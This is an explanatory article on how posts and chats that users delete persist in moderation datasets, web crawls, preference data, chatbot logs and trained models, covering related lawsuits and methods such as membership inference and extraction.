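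Anyone may download these collections, so nobody has a complete list of the copies. Detoxify, the toxicity classifier that Goyal and colleagues use for comparison, was trained on both. If a commenter persuaded one host to delete a comment, Detoxify's weights would not change.

People who post about suicide on Reddit have more at stake when a dataset keeps their posts. Researchers who want to detect suicide risk often use r/SuicideWatch, where people in crisis ask for help. r/SuicideWatch and r/depression are also among the 100 communities in Chandrasekharan and colleagues' dataset, and each contributed at least 5,616 removed comments. Some of these may be cruel replies that the moderators were right to remove, while others may come from people in distress who broke a rule. Reagle found that people delete posts on such subjects unusually often, but the deleted posts remain in datasets that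 had already saved them.

NudeNet is a dataset of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, which developers use to train models that detect nudity. The people depicted have the most at stake, and they may never have posted anything. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* that it had found nearly 680 images it knew or suspected to be abusive or harmful material of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The Centre didn't search for abuse images that were new to it, so the true number may be higher.

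Academic Torrents had offered the dataset for download since June 2019. After the charity sent a removal notice, the identified images were no longer available there, but the site could not delete copies that people had already downloaded. The charity found more than 250 academic works that had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. The charity did not report in its announcement that the classifier had been retrained.

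The abuse images make up about 0.1% of the dataset. Retraining a classifier without them would probably make little difference to how well it detects nudity, so accuracy is a poor reason to keep using the old classifier. The removal also depended on a charity that could recognize the images. The charity was looking for abuse of minors, so its work doesn't help an adult whose photo somebody copied from a social media page before she took it down.

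### The hate-speech examples that disappear

Evans and colleagues tried to assemble training data from existing hate-speech datasets. Some contained only tweet IDs, so they had to fetch the tweets from Twitter again. They also checked the IDs from a dataset by Founta and colleagues that included the full text. Of 127,491 tweets in total, 58,136 (45.6%) had become unavailable.

| Dataset | Tweets | Unavailable | Account suspended | Tweet or account deleted | Account private |
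| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founta (abuse and hate) | 99,996 | 46,139 | 18,436 | 22,501 | 4,974 |
| Waseem and Hovy (racism and sexism) | 16,907 | 6,537 | 4,859 | 1,295 | 378 |
| Benevolent sexism | 7,210 | 4,799 | 1,491 | 2,925 | 375 |
| Hostile sexism | 3,378 | 661 | 200 | 375 | 86 |
| All | 127,491 | 58,136 | 24,986 | 27,096 | 5,813 |

Deletions account for 46.6% of the missing tweets and suspensions for 43.0%. The overall loss is not much higher than the 39% that Elmas found in a random sample of tweets from 2020, but the losses are concentrated in particular labels. Evans and colleagues could retrieve only 12 of the 1,970 tweets labelled "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, so they used only its examples of sexism.

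They also had to drop the collection on benevolent sexism, which covers remarks that sound like compliments but rest on a stereotype. Only 631 of the 2,411 tweets they could still retrieve were distinct, and the rest were retweets. Because a retweet disappears along with the original, a few users' deletions may explain many of the losses in this collection.

The Founta dataset avoided such losses because it was published as two files, one with the tweets' text and one with their IDs. Evans and colleagues suggest that researchers should prefer this to sharing IDs alone, because labeled datasets are expensive and shouldn't decay. But the text file still contains the 22,501 tweets whose authors deleted them or closed their accounts. If people using the dataset can't match the two files, they can't delete those tweets, because they don't know which lines of text to remove. While a tweet was still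 up, anyone could also have found its author by searching Twitter for a sentence from the text file.

Researchers still use the deleted tweets. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) uses 85,966 posts from the Founta dataset, excluding those labeled as spam. If users deleted these posts about as often as the others in the dataset, they had taken down roughly 19,000 of them.

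Dataset makers have an incentive to keep the text of posts. In *Toxic language detection*, Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023) reviewed 54 Arabic datasets on 18 criteria. They treat whether a dataset includes text, instead of only IDs, as one aspect of how easily others can reuse it. Their criteria also cover whether annotators received emotional and financial support, but not whether the people who wrote the posts can have them removed.

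A dataset that stores full text keeps posts that people deleted, while one that stores only IDs may lose the examples a classifier needs most. These problems involve different posts, so researchers could reduce both by keeping tweets from suspended accounts and dropping those that users deleted. Of the 1,958 racist tweets that Evans and colleagues could not retrieve, 1,920 came from suspended accounts and 38 had been deleted. If the original researchers had kept the text of the suspended accounts' tweets and dropped only the 38, the dataset would still have 1,932 of its 1,970 examples. Across all the datasets, keeping suspended accounts' tweets while dropping deleted and private ones would leave 74% of the tweets, compared with the 54% that were still available.

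This compromise would do less for the benevolent sexism data, where authors had deleted about 41% of the tweets. People may come to regret a condescending remark and delete it, but may not bother to delete a slur they posted from an account they expect to lose. Classifiers for milder or more ambiguous harms will therefore lose more training data if researchers respect deletions. Suspended users also can't delete anything while locked out, so some of the 24,986 tweets from suspended accounts may be ones their authors would like to delete.

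### Training without the deleted posts

Synthetic examples avoid the problem of deletion if nobody ever posted them. ToxiGen has over 274,000 examples that a language model generated about various groups. In another project, trained annotators wrote about 40,000 entries over four rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a model on the dataset and examined its results, and the annotators then added harder entries. This collection covers disability, gender identity and other subjects on which Evans and colleagues found few real examples. Researchers can fill such gaps by writing more examples instead of waiting for people to post abuse.

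Old posts also become less useful as training data, which weakens the case for keeping them. When Ali and colleagues tested models from an earlier hate-speech project on newer social media posts, accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. People invent new slurs and misspell old ones to get past filters, and a tweet deleted years ago is a poor guide to these. Goyal and colleagues' result of 0.72 does not contradict this, since their test comments date from the same ten months as their training data.

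Synthetic examples become outdated in the same way, because the language model that generates them can only write insults it has learned. Ali and colleagues tried to find new slurs by using software to search recent posts for words that people used in the same way as known slurs. Reviewers rejected 36% of the suggestions as harmless or irrelevant. The method also needed new real posts, and users will delete some of these.

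Developers could also avoid training on removed posts by giving a general language model a community's rules and asking whether a post breaks them. Goyal and colleagues compared this approach, using GPT-4o, with a small Mistral model trained on each community's own removals. The trained model's F1 was 76.9% on r/AskHistorians, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. The gap was smaller on r/changemyview (91.8% to 74.9%) and smaller still on r/politics (78.1% to 72.2%). Training on removed comments helped most in communities with unusual standards, such as r/AskHistorians.

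GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so the gap may have narrowed. The test also measured how well a model predicts moderators' decisions, which is a different skill from recognizing harm. A general model may correctly classify a joke as harmless and still fail to predict that r/AskHistorians will remove it. For hate speech or threats, where communities mostly agree, a general model might need far fewer examples from each community.

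None of these results shows how accurate a classifier would be if researchers replaced all its deleted training posts with synthetic ones and changed nothing else. That comparison would measure any accuracy lost by respecting deletions. Rewriting the posts would be a compromise between keeping and replacing them. Park and colleagues lightly paraphrased the comments they quoted in their paper, which makes them harder to trace by searching. But a paraphrase of "My sister thinks I stopped drinking and I haven't" still reveals the same facts, and the person who posted it might object to the paraphrase as much as to the original.

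Developers would still need real posts to check that a classifier trained on synthetic examples works in practice. But a test set can be much smaller than a training set, and checking a few thousand posts for deletions before each use is far more practical than checking two million. Removing a post from a test set also doesn't require retraining a model, because no model was trained on it.

### Chatbot conversations flagged for safety

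AI companies collect another kind of safety data from people's conversations with chatbots. Automated systems score the chats and flag those that seem to break the rules. These conversations are usually private, and the company holds the original, so it is much more likely than an outside archive to know what a user has deleted. The company's terms determine what happens to a flagged chat after that.

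Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, removes a deleted conversation from the user's history immediately and from its storage systems within 30 days. But if its systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, according to its page *How long do you store my data?* as it stood in July 2026. The terms make no exception for flagged chats that the user deletes, and they allow Anthropic to keep any chat as necessary to combat violations. Its terms for business products set the same periods.

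The score can therefore remain on file for five years or more after the text is deleted. If the system misclassified a conversation, for instance by taking a novelist's murder scene for a real plan, someone looking at the score in the sixth year would have no way to tell that it was a mistake, because the chat would no longer be there to reread.

Anthropic can also use flagged chats to improve its models. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company may still process flagged content even if they do. A copy of the policy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the permitted purposes as improving the detection of harmful content, enforcing Anthropic's policies and advancing AI safety research. An earlier version specifically mentioned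 training models for the company's Trust and Safety team.

Anthropic's published terms don't make clear whether it can train safety classifiers on a chat that it has flagged and the user has deleted. Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats, but it makes this promise in its explanation of the setting that lets users allow training. The rules on flagged chats apply even to users who have refused to allow training. Deletion does not affect training runs already in progress or models that have finished training.

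OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT are less specific. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the user's account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons, such as a court order. It may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The page does not mention safety scores or give a maximum retention period for flagged chats, whereas flagged Claude chats ordinarily have one.

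Companies have a safety reason to keep some of this material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. For example, someone planning an attack might spread harmless-looking questions over many chats. Under an arrangement offered to eligible business customers, OpenAI keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers, so its safety systems judged each of these interactions separately. In August 2026 it announced Private Safety Processing, a method meant to detect patterns across interactions while still honoring that arrangement, and planned to start introducing it in September.

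Even these customers can't have everything erased. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them and report them as US law requires. This exception is narrow and has a stated purpose. The general exception for "security" in ChatGPT's terms leaves much more to the company's judgment, and a user who deletes a chat can't tell whether it applies.

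## Deleted content in language-model training data and chat logs

The developer of a general language model rarely knows which posts in the training corpus have since been removed. When an author deletes a post, it stays in the corpus unless someone edits the stored files. The deletion affects the next model only if the developer trains on the edited files or on newly collected ones.

### Reddit posts as training examples

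Redditors often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Völske, Potthast and colleagues saw that these posts could serve as training examples for automatic summarization. In *TL;DR* (2017), they describe extracting about 3.8 million pairs of text and summary from Baumgartner's Reddit archive, covering 2006 to 2016. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI cut this collection down to 123,169 posts. More than half came from r/relationships, where people tell strangers about their partners, affairs and divorces.

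The OpenAI team showed people two summaries of the same post and asked which was better, collecting about 65,000 such comparisons. They used the answers to train a reward model, which takes a post *x* and a summary *y* and gives a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If people preferred summary *y*₁ to *y*₂, training reduces

*L* = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

When the two scores are equal, the model gives the preferred summary a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. When the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The team then adjusted a language model's weights so that its summaries of posts got high scores from the reward model. One person's account of a failing marriage could therefore affect both the reward model and the model that wrote the summaries. Companies later trained chatbots with the same general method.

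Deleting the post from Reddit doesn't change these files or the next model somebody trains on them. Researchers have kept using the files. For example, Rafailov and colleagues tested a popular alternative to reward models on the same posts in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Nobody seems to have counted how many of the posts have since disappeared. Reagle found that users deleted more than half of the posts in a similar community, r/relationship_advice. The share here is probably lower, because the archive's first bulk collection missed posts that users had deleted by 2015.

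The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Ethayarajh and colleagues released in 2023, infers preferences from Reddit votes. If a newer comment has a higher score than an older one, SHP counts the newer comment as the better answer, since it scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. The dataset has about 385,000 such pairs from 18 communities, including r/AskDocs, r/legaladvice and r/AskHR, where people ask about their health, legal troubles and jobs.

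SHP excludes posts and comments from accounts that no longer existed when the data was collected. It has no built-in way to apply later deletions, so they also don't change the dataset or the next model trained on it. But the files include Reddit's ID for each post and comment, so someone with a copy and access to Reddit could find the deleted ones and remove them, along with every pair that contains a deleted comment or belongs to a deleted post.

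Anthropic has used Reddit votes for a similar purpose. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues trained preference models partly on pairs of Reddit comments with different scores. According to National Law Review's *Beyond Copyright* (2025), the researchers named r/explainlikeimfive, r/changemyview and r/WritingPrompts among the sources of good samples. Reddit later cited the 2021 paper in its lawsuit against Anthropic.

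### Web crawls that keep old snapshots

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download the results. Each crawl is a separate snapshot, so a forum page that disappears from the web stays in the earlier snapshots that include it.

Developers often train on old crawls. Google researchers built C4, a widely used training corpus, from the April 2019 crawl. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, combines 96 crawls going back to 2013. A page that its owner deleted in 2015 can still end up in a model trained in 2026. Deleting a page keeps it out of the next model only if the developer limits training to crawls made after the deletion, and even then another site may have copied the text.

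Some publishers have asked Common Crawl to remove their pages from old snapshots. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had told publishers, including members of the Danish Rights Alliance, that it was complying, although its content files appeared not to have changed since 2016. Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, told Reisner that the file format was meant to be immutable. Reisner also found that the search tool on Common Crawl's website reported no captures for some news sites whose pages were still in the files, which would have misled those sites' publishers if they used it to check on a removal request.

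Common Crawl replied in a 2025 post, *Setting the Record Straight*, denying that it had lied to publishers. It said that its crawler collects only publicly accessible pages and does not log in to sites or go behind paywalls. The statement about paywalls does not settle whether the old files still contain what publishers asked it to remove.

Common Crawl could remove a page despite the immutable format by writing a new file without the page and withdrawing the old one, but it would have to do this for every snapshot containing the page. Publishers know their own web addresses and have lawyers to write to Common Crawl. The person who posted the invented comment about three weeks without sleep doesn't own the forum and would first have to find out which snapshots include the thread.

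### Image datasets made of links

LAION-5B, released in 2022, lists 5.85 billion links to images, each with a caption. LAION, the German nonprofit behind it, did not distribute the images, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from the original sites. The dataset therefore works rather like a list of tweet IDs.

Deletion is more effective for a dataset that lists links to photos than for a text corpus, but it still has gaps. Developers who downloaded a photo before it was deleted still have it and can use it for their next model. The list also keeps the caption, which may name the person in the photo. And a link may keep working after someone deletes the post that contained it, if the host still serves the image file.

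LAION can also remove links from its dataset. It withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified links to child sexual abuse images, and published a new version without 2,236 suspect links in August 2024. The change did not affect older downloads or image generators already trained on images from the original list, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

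### Short-lived posts put to use for safety

4chan, an anonymous message board, automatically removes threads to make room for new ones. It keeps some in a temporary archive for a few days before deleting them. Unlike deletion by an author or removal by a moderator, this expiry involves no decision about a particular post. Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) saved 134.5 million posts from the site's "Politically Incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism, and described them in *Raiders of the Lost Kek*. The posts date from June 2016 to November 2019, and almost all would otherwise have been gone within days.

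Developers usually try to filter text like this out of training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether including some of it might help. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open language model with about a billion weights, on a fixed amount of text from C4, roughly 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and added 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, from none to 25%. They trained each mixture twice from different random starting points to see how much the results varied by chance.

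As they expected, models with more 4chan text produced more toxic output when left alone. But the models also represented toxicity more distinctly, so a simple classifier reading their internal activity could separate toxic from harmless text more accurately. The researchers used this in a method called inference-time intervention. They found the parts of the model where such a classifier worked best, then pushed the activity there away from toxicity as the model wrote:

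*h*(new) = *h* + α · σ · *θ*

Here *h* is the activity in one part of the model, *θ* is the direction from toxic to harmless text, σ is how much the activity normally varies along that direction, and α sets how hard to push. The weights stay the same. If a model mixes toxicity with other concepts, a push along *θ* disturbs those too, so a representation that separates them better should allow a stronger push with less damage.

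The results fit that explanation. With strong steering, the models trained on about 10% 4chan text were less toxic than the steered models trained on C4 alone. Adding more 4chan text made the results worse. The benefit appeared on two standard tests of toxic output, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The models trained on toxic text also lost less of their general ability for a given reduction in toxicity.

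This is fairly good evidence that removing every toxic text can make a small model harder to correct, but weaker evidence for keeping any particular post. The models were tiny by current standards. 4chan was also the only source of toxic text, so the experiment doesn't show whether invented toxic text would have worked as well. If it would, developers could get the same benefit without using anyone's expired posts.

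4chan users have even less control over saved copies of their posts than Reddit users. They have no accounts, so they would struggle to prove a post was theirs when asking for its removal. Some may have written things only because they expected the thread to disappear. After a thread expires on the site, its posts remain in the research files and in the training data of the next model trained on those files.

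### Platforms that train on their own users' posts

A platform is in the best position to honor a deletion because it runs the database that held the post. If Meta or LinkedIn collects posts afresh for its next model, posts that users have already deleted will be missing. But if the company reuses training files from an earlier collection, deleted posts will remain in them unless engineers have connected those files to the deletion system.

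In October 2026 Meta set out to collect data beyond its own platforms. According to *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (Kubicki, 2026), new terms would let Meta crawl websites linked to a business's products or services and train on their content. The terms covered anyone who used Meta's products for business, including a shop that ran a Facebook page or a WhatsApp channel but never bought an ad. The Commercial Terms then in force, from March 2024, had no crawling clause.

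Meta postponed the terms from 30 October to 20 November, removed the word "train" from the list of permitted uses, and limited those uses to advertising and business products. Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* that Meta then suspended the update altogether in early November. By then, a Norwegian court had granted a temporary injunction against the terms in a case backed by 180 media companies, and the UK's competition authority had said it would investigate.

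The new terms are therefore not in force, but a narrower version already applies to advertisers. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that the existing ad terms let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training.

Users in the EU and UK can object to Meta's use of their information for its AI. This objection is separate from the business terms, although those terms led many people to look for it. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, found two options on Instagram's help pages, one covering the use of a person's information for Meta AI and one concerning third parties. Two users reported that Meta had approved their objections. Cole also tried the form from a US account, using software that made the connection appear to come from London and then Belgium, but Meta refused access. The right to object may depend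 on where a person opened the account.

Such an objection covers personal data, which is only part of what a company's website contains. A portrait photographer's name and face on a business site would probably count, but their prices probably would not. Cole also writes that the GDPR requires explicit consent for using personal data, but consent is only one of the legal grounds it offers. Meta relies on another, its "legitimate interests", so it can use the data of anyone who doesn't object.

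### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sells AI companies access to its posts. Google reportedly pays $60 million a year, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*. Licensees agree to receive deletion notices and stop using the deleted posts. Anthropic has no such license, and Reddit sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025.

Reddit alleges that Anthropic scraped posts and comments between December 2021 and October 2024 to train Claude, and that its bots bypassed technical barriers and accessed the site more than 100,000 times. In the complaint, as quoted in *Reddit sues Anthropic over AI scraping that retained users' deleted posts*, Reddit also says that Anthropic "has refused to agree to respect Reddit users' basic privacy rights", including the removal of deleted posts from its systems. Reddit adds that without a license it cannot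 ensure that scrapers respect deletions, and that users cannot find out who has their posts.

Reddit's claim is mainly that Anthropic kept posts after users deleted them, since Anthropic could have scraped the posts while they were still public. Reddit also argues that there is no way to confirm whether deleted posts remain in Claude, but this does not show that any do.

Reddit wants damages, Anthropic's profits from the posts, and an order barring further use of Reddit data. PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training* reports that Reddit also wants Anthropic to stop commercial use of technology derived from Reddit content, potentially including Claude. That would go much further than a licensee's duty to stop using a deleted post.

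Anthropic said that it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself, as UNB reported. So far it has mostly argued about which court should hear the case. Reddit brought five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here Reddit's servers), interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition. Anthropic moved the case to federal court on 3 July 2025, arguing that it was a copyright case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025), Anthropic argued that Reddit had presented a "quintessential" copyright claim as contract and tort claims because it doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts.

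Federal copyright law overrides a state claim if the work is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects rights equivalent to copyright. Judge Trina Thompson accepted that Reddit's content meets the first condition, but found that each of the five claims involved something more than copying. She sent the case back to the San Francisco court on 30 March 2026. The extra element in the contract claim was Reddit's ban on commercial scraping. In the interference claim, it was users' privacy rights under their agreement with Reddit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). A promise about deletion could therefore matter legally even though the people who deleted the posts are not parties to the case.

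The order decides which court hears the case, not who should win. Thompson wrote that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, but Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that such statements rest on Reddit's allegations. Anthropic's lawyer likewise called the contract theory "an allegation of a bargain" at the hearing. The party that moves a case to federal court also has to show that the case belongs there, and judges resolve doubts against that party.

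As of late September 2026, the case was back in state court and Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits. No court had found that Anthropic kept a deleted post or that Claude had learned from one. The return to state court could still hurt Anthropic, because fair use, which has helped AI companies in some cases about books, is a defense to copyright claims, not to claims for breach of contract.

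Reddit's approach may not work everywhere. In a separate suit against the scraping company SerpApi and others, a court dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because it considered them copyright claims in substance, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). If Reddit wins against Anthropic, any money would go to Reddit. Someone who deleted a post would benefit only if a court order or settlement required Anthropic to remove it.

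### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

In 2025, a court made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the chat, in which case the remaining chats would understate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, wanted to find out whether the publishers were right, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

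On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan note in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data covered by a legal right to erasure. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and she refused within days, saying it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate.

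The order applied to people using ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to most businesses using OpenAI's API. It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu plans, or to businesses under whose agreements OpenAI never stored their data. Deleted chats still disappeared from users' histories, but OpenAI kept a copy in separate storage. In a public statement, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access this copy, and only to meet legal obligations. It also said that the order did not change which chats it used for training.

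OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement with the publishers that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI could resume deleting chats within 30 days, except those from certain accounts the publishers had identified. It still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, including chats that users had deleted, unless they came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

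In October 2025 OpenAI said the remaining data came from April to September 2025. The period probably starts before the order because chats that users had deleted in the previous 30 days were still on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it would not hand these logs to the Times or the court "at this time", and gave no date for deleting them. *23rd October 2025* (Willison, 2025) quotes a report that the logs would "still be accessible". In context, this seems to mean that they remained available as possible evidence, which does not contradict OpenAI's statement.

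In a separate dispute over chat logs, the publishers asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations without users' names, and on 5 January 2026 a federal court upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business. The sample was separate from the deleted chats that OpenAI had set aside in 2025.

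In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). They allege, but have not proven, that OpenAI concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and chat logs for their articles. A Ukrainian report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), describes their other unproven allegations that OpenAI built an internal database of about 78 million anonymized conversations before the Times sued, redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that they were useless, and deleted billions of outputs despite its duty to preserve them.

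If the search tools can find newspaper articles in the training data, as claimed, they could probably also find deleted posts. That would make it harder for the developer to argue that finding a deleted post is impractical.

*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Sidney Stein approved the filing of 56 outside briefs in the underlying case on 6 November 2026 and was due to consider whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. A chat that someone in Chicago deleted in the summer of 2025 may therefore be kept for well over a year beyond the usual 30 days, even though the user followed OpenAI's instructions.

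## Whether a trained model still holds a deleted post

Nobody can search a model's weights for a deleted post the way a developer can search training files. Saying that a model "still has" a post may mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would establish it |
| --- | --- |
| The post was in the training data | The training files, or reliable records of their contents |
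| It influenced the weights | A comparison with the same model trained without it |
| Someone can detect that it was in the training data | A membership inference test with a known false-alarm rate |
| Someone can get its text out of the model | Extraction, which means prompting the model until it reproduces the text |

Whether a model trained on a comment is a separate question from whether it reproduces the comment's text. A model may have trained on the invented comment about three weeks without sleep and never reproduce it. Even if the developer had removed the original comment, a model may reproduce the sentence about the sister because it trained on the reply that quoted that sentence.

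### Comparing models trained with and without the post

To define influence, imagine training the same model on the same data except for one post. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use a model retrained in this way as the reference for judging whether a removal worked. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so even two runs on identical data produce different weights. A post has influenced the weights if leaving it out changes the range of models that training tends to produce. One simple measure is the change in loss, which is how badly the model predicts the post:

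influence of *x* = average *L*(*x*) without *x* − average *L*(*x*) with *x*

Each average covers several training runs.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested how removing texts from the training data affected two small language models. They gave each model extra training on 1,000 texts, then repeated the training without 200 of them and measured the change in loss on those 200. Repeating the training on all 1,000 texts with different random choices changed the loss by less than 1% as much on average, so the 200 texts clearly influenced the models. But the models went through each text six times, and the 200 made up a fifth of the extra training data. The effect of one comment among trillions of words is probably too small to distinguish from chance.

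The answer also depends on whether "without the post" means that the post was left out of the training data or that it was never published. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* that publishing a text can change other texts in the training data. For example, nobody would have written a reply quoting a comment if the comment had never been posted, so a model trained on the reply is still partly influenced by the comment.

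### How researchers measure extraction

To test for extraction, researchers give a model the beginning of a training passage and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the original words. For a continuation of 50 tokens, *z*₁ to *z*₅₀, this is

*p* = P(*z*₁ | beginning) × P(*z*₂ | beginning, *z*₁) × … × P(*z*₅₀ | beginning, *z*₁ … *z*₄₉)

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used 50 tokens for both the beginning and the continuation, and counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or once in 1,000 attempts. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole continuation only about 0.5% of the time.

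Researchers tested 14 models on 200 books, starting a new passage every ten characters. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, had trained on a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. It had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. For the first Harry Potter novel, passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of the text. The researchers could get a nearly perfect copy of that novel by giving the model the first few words of chapter one. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel in the same collection, coverage was below 0.4% even with a much lower probability threshold.

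The researchers also tested the model on books published after its training data ended. In one 2025 novel, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations was at least a trillion times less likely than the threshold. Chance therefore can't explain the extracted passages. But extraction doesn't show which copy of a text the model learned from. Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced Bible verses and part of a Barack Obama speech that one of the books quotes, probably because both appear all over the web.

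The invented comment has thirteen words, so it is too short for this test. A tester could give the model "My sister thinks I stopped" and see whether it continues with "drinking", but a model that was never trained on the comment might produce that word too. Extraction is stronger evidence when the post is long, such as the detailed accounts of relationships people write on advice forums.

### How well membership inference works

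In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied the simpler problem of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. Models tend to predict their training texts slightly better than similar texts they weren't trained on, so the simplest test flags any text with a low loss. Researchers often report a test's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text (a "member") above a random text from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

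A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict, such as "thanks for your help". Stronger tests allow for this by training many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checking which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights for this purpose. When the target model had trained on its data only once, as is common for large models, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. Repetition made detection easier, and one model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

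Hayes and colleagues then looked at the 1,000 texts that the test had flagged most confidently. Of these, 713 were members. Guessing would have found about 500, since half of all the candidates were members. None of the 713 was realistically extractable, so a text can be detectable without being reproducible. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it.

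The results for individual texts were also unstable. For many texts that were in the training data, the test was right only about half the time, and its answer could change with the random order of training. Someone who tests a single comment may therefore get different answers from two versions of a model, even if both were trained on it.

### What makes a model memorize a post

Ordinary training data makes it hard to separate the causes of memorization, because a text that appears often may also be easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, solved this by inserting texts at random. They trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and added each test text between 0 and 256 times. For the larger model and corpus, the best of four simple membership tests achieved these AUCs:

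| Copies in training data | Invented biographies | Passages from little-read books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger models memorized texts after fewer copies. Models trained on more data needed more copies, because each copy made up a smaller share of the data. If the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model did not memorize them.

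The evidence on unusual wording is less controlled. Hayes and colleagues found that the texts easiest to detect tended to be longer and contain rarer words, but they did not vary length and word rarity independently. A post with many odd spellings or a distinctive username is probably easier to detect than a plain one of the same length.

A comment that appears once in the training data is therefore hard to detect and unlikely to be extractable. Commercial models have many more weights than the Hubble models, which increases memorization, but they also train on far more text, which reduces it. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble corpus contains.

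A comment quoted on dozens of sites is easier to detect in a trained model. In the Hubble models, detection was almost perfect for text that appeared 64 times in the training data. Developers often remove duplicate pages before training, but this can miss a quotation inside an otherwise different page. If a comment has 64 copies and its author deletes the original, 63 remain, so the deletion would hardly change what the next model memorizes.

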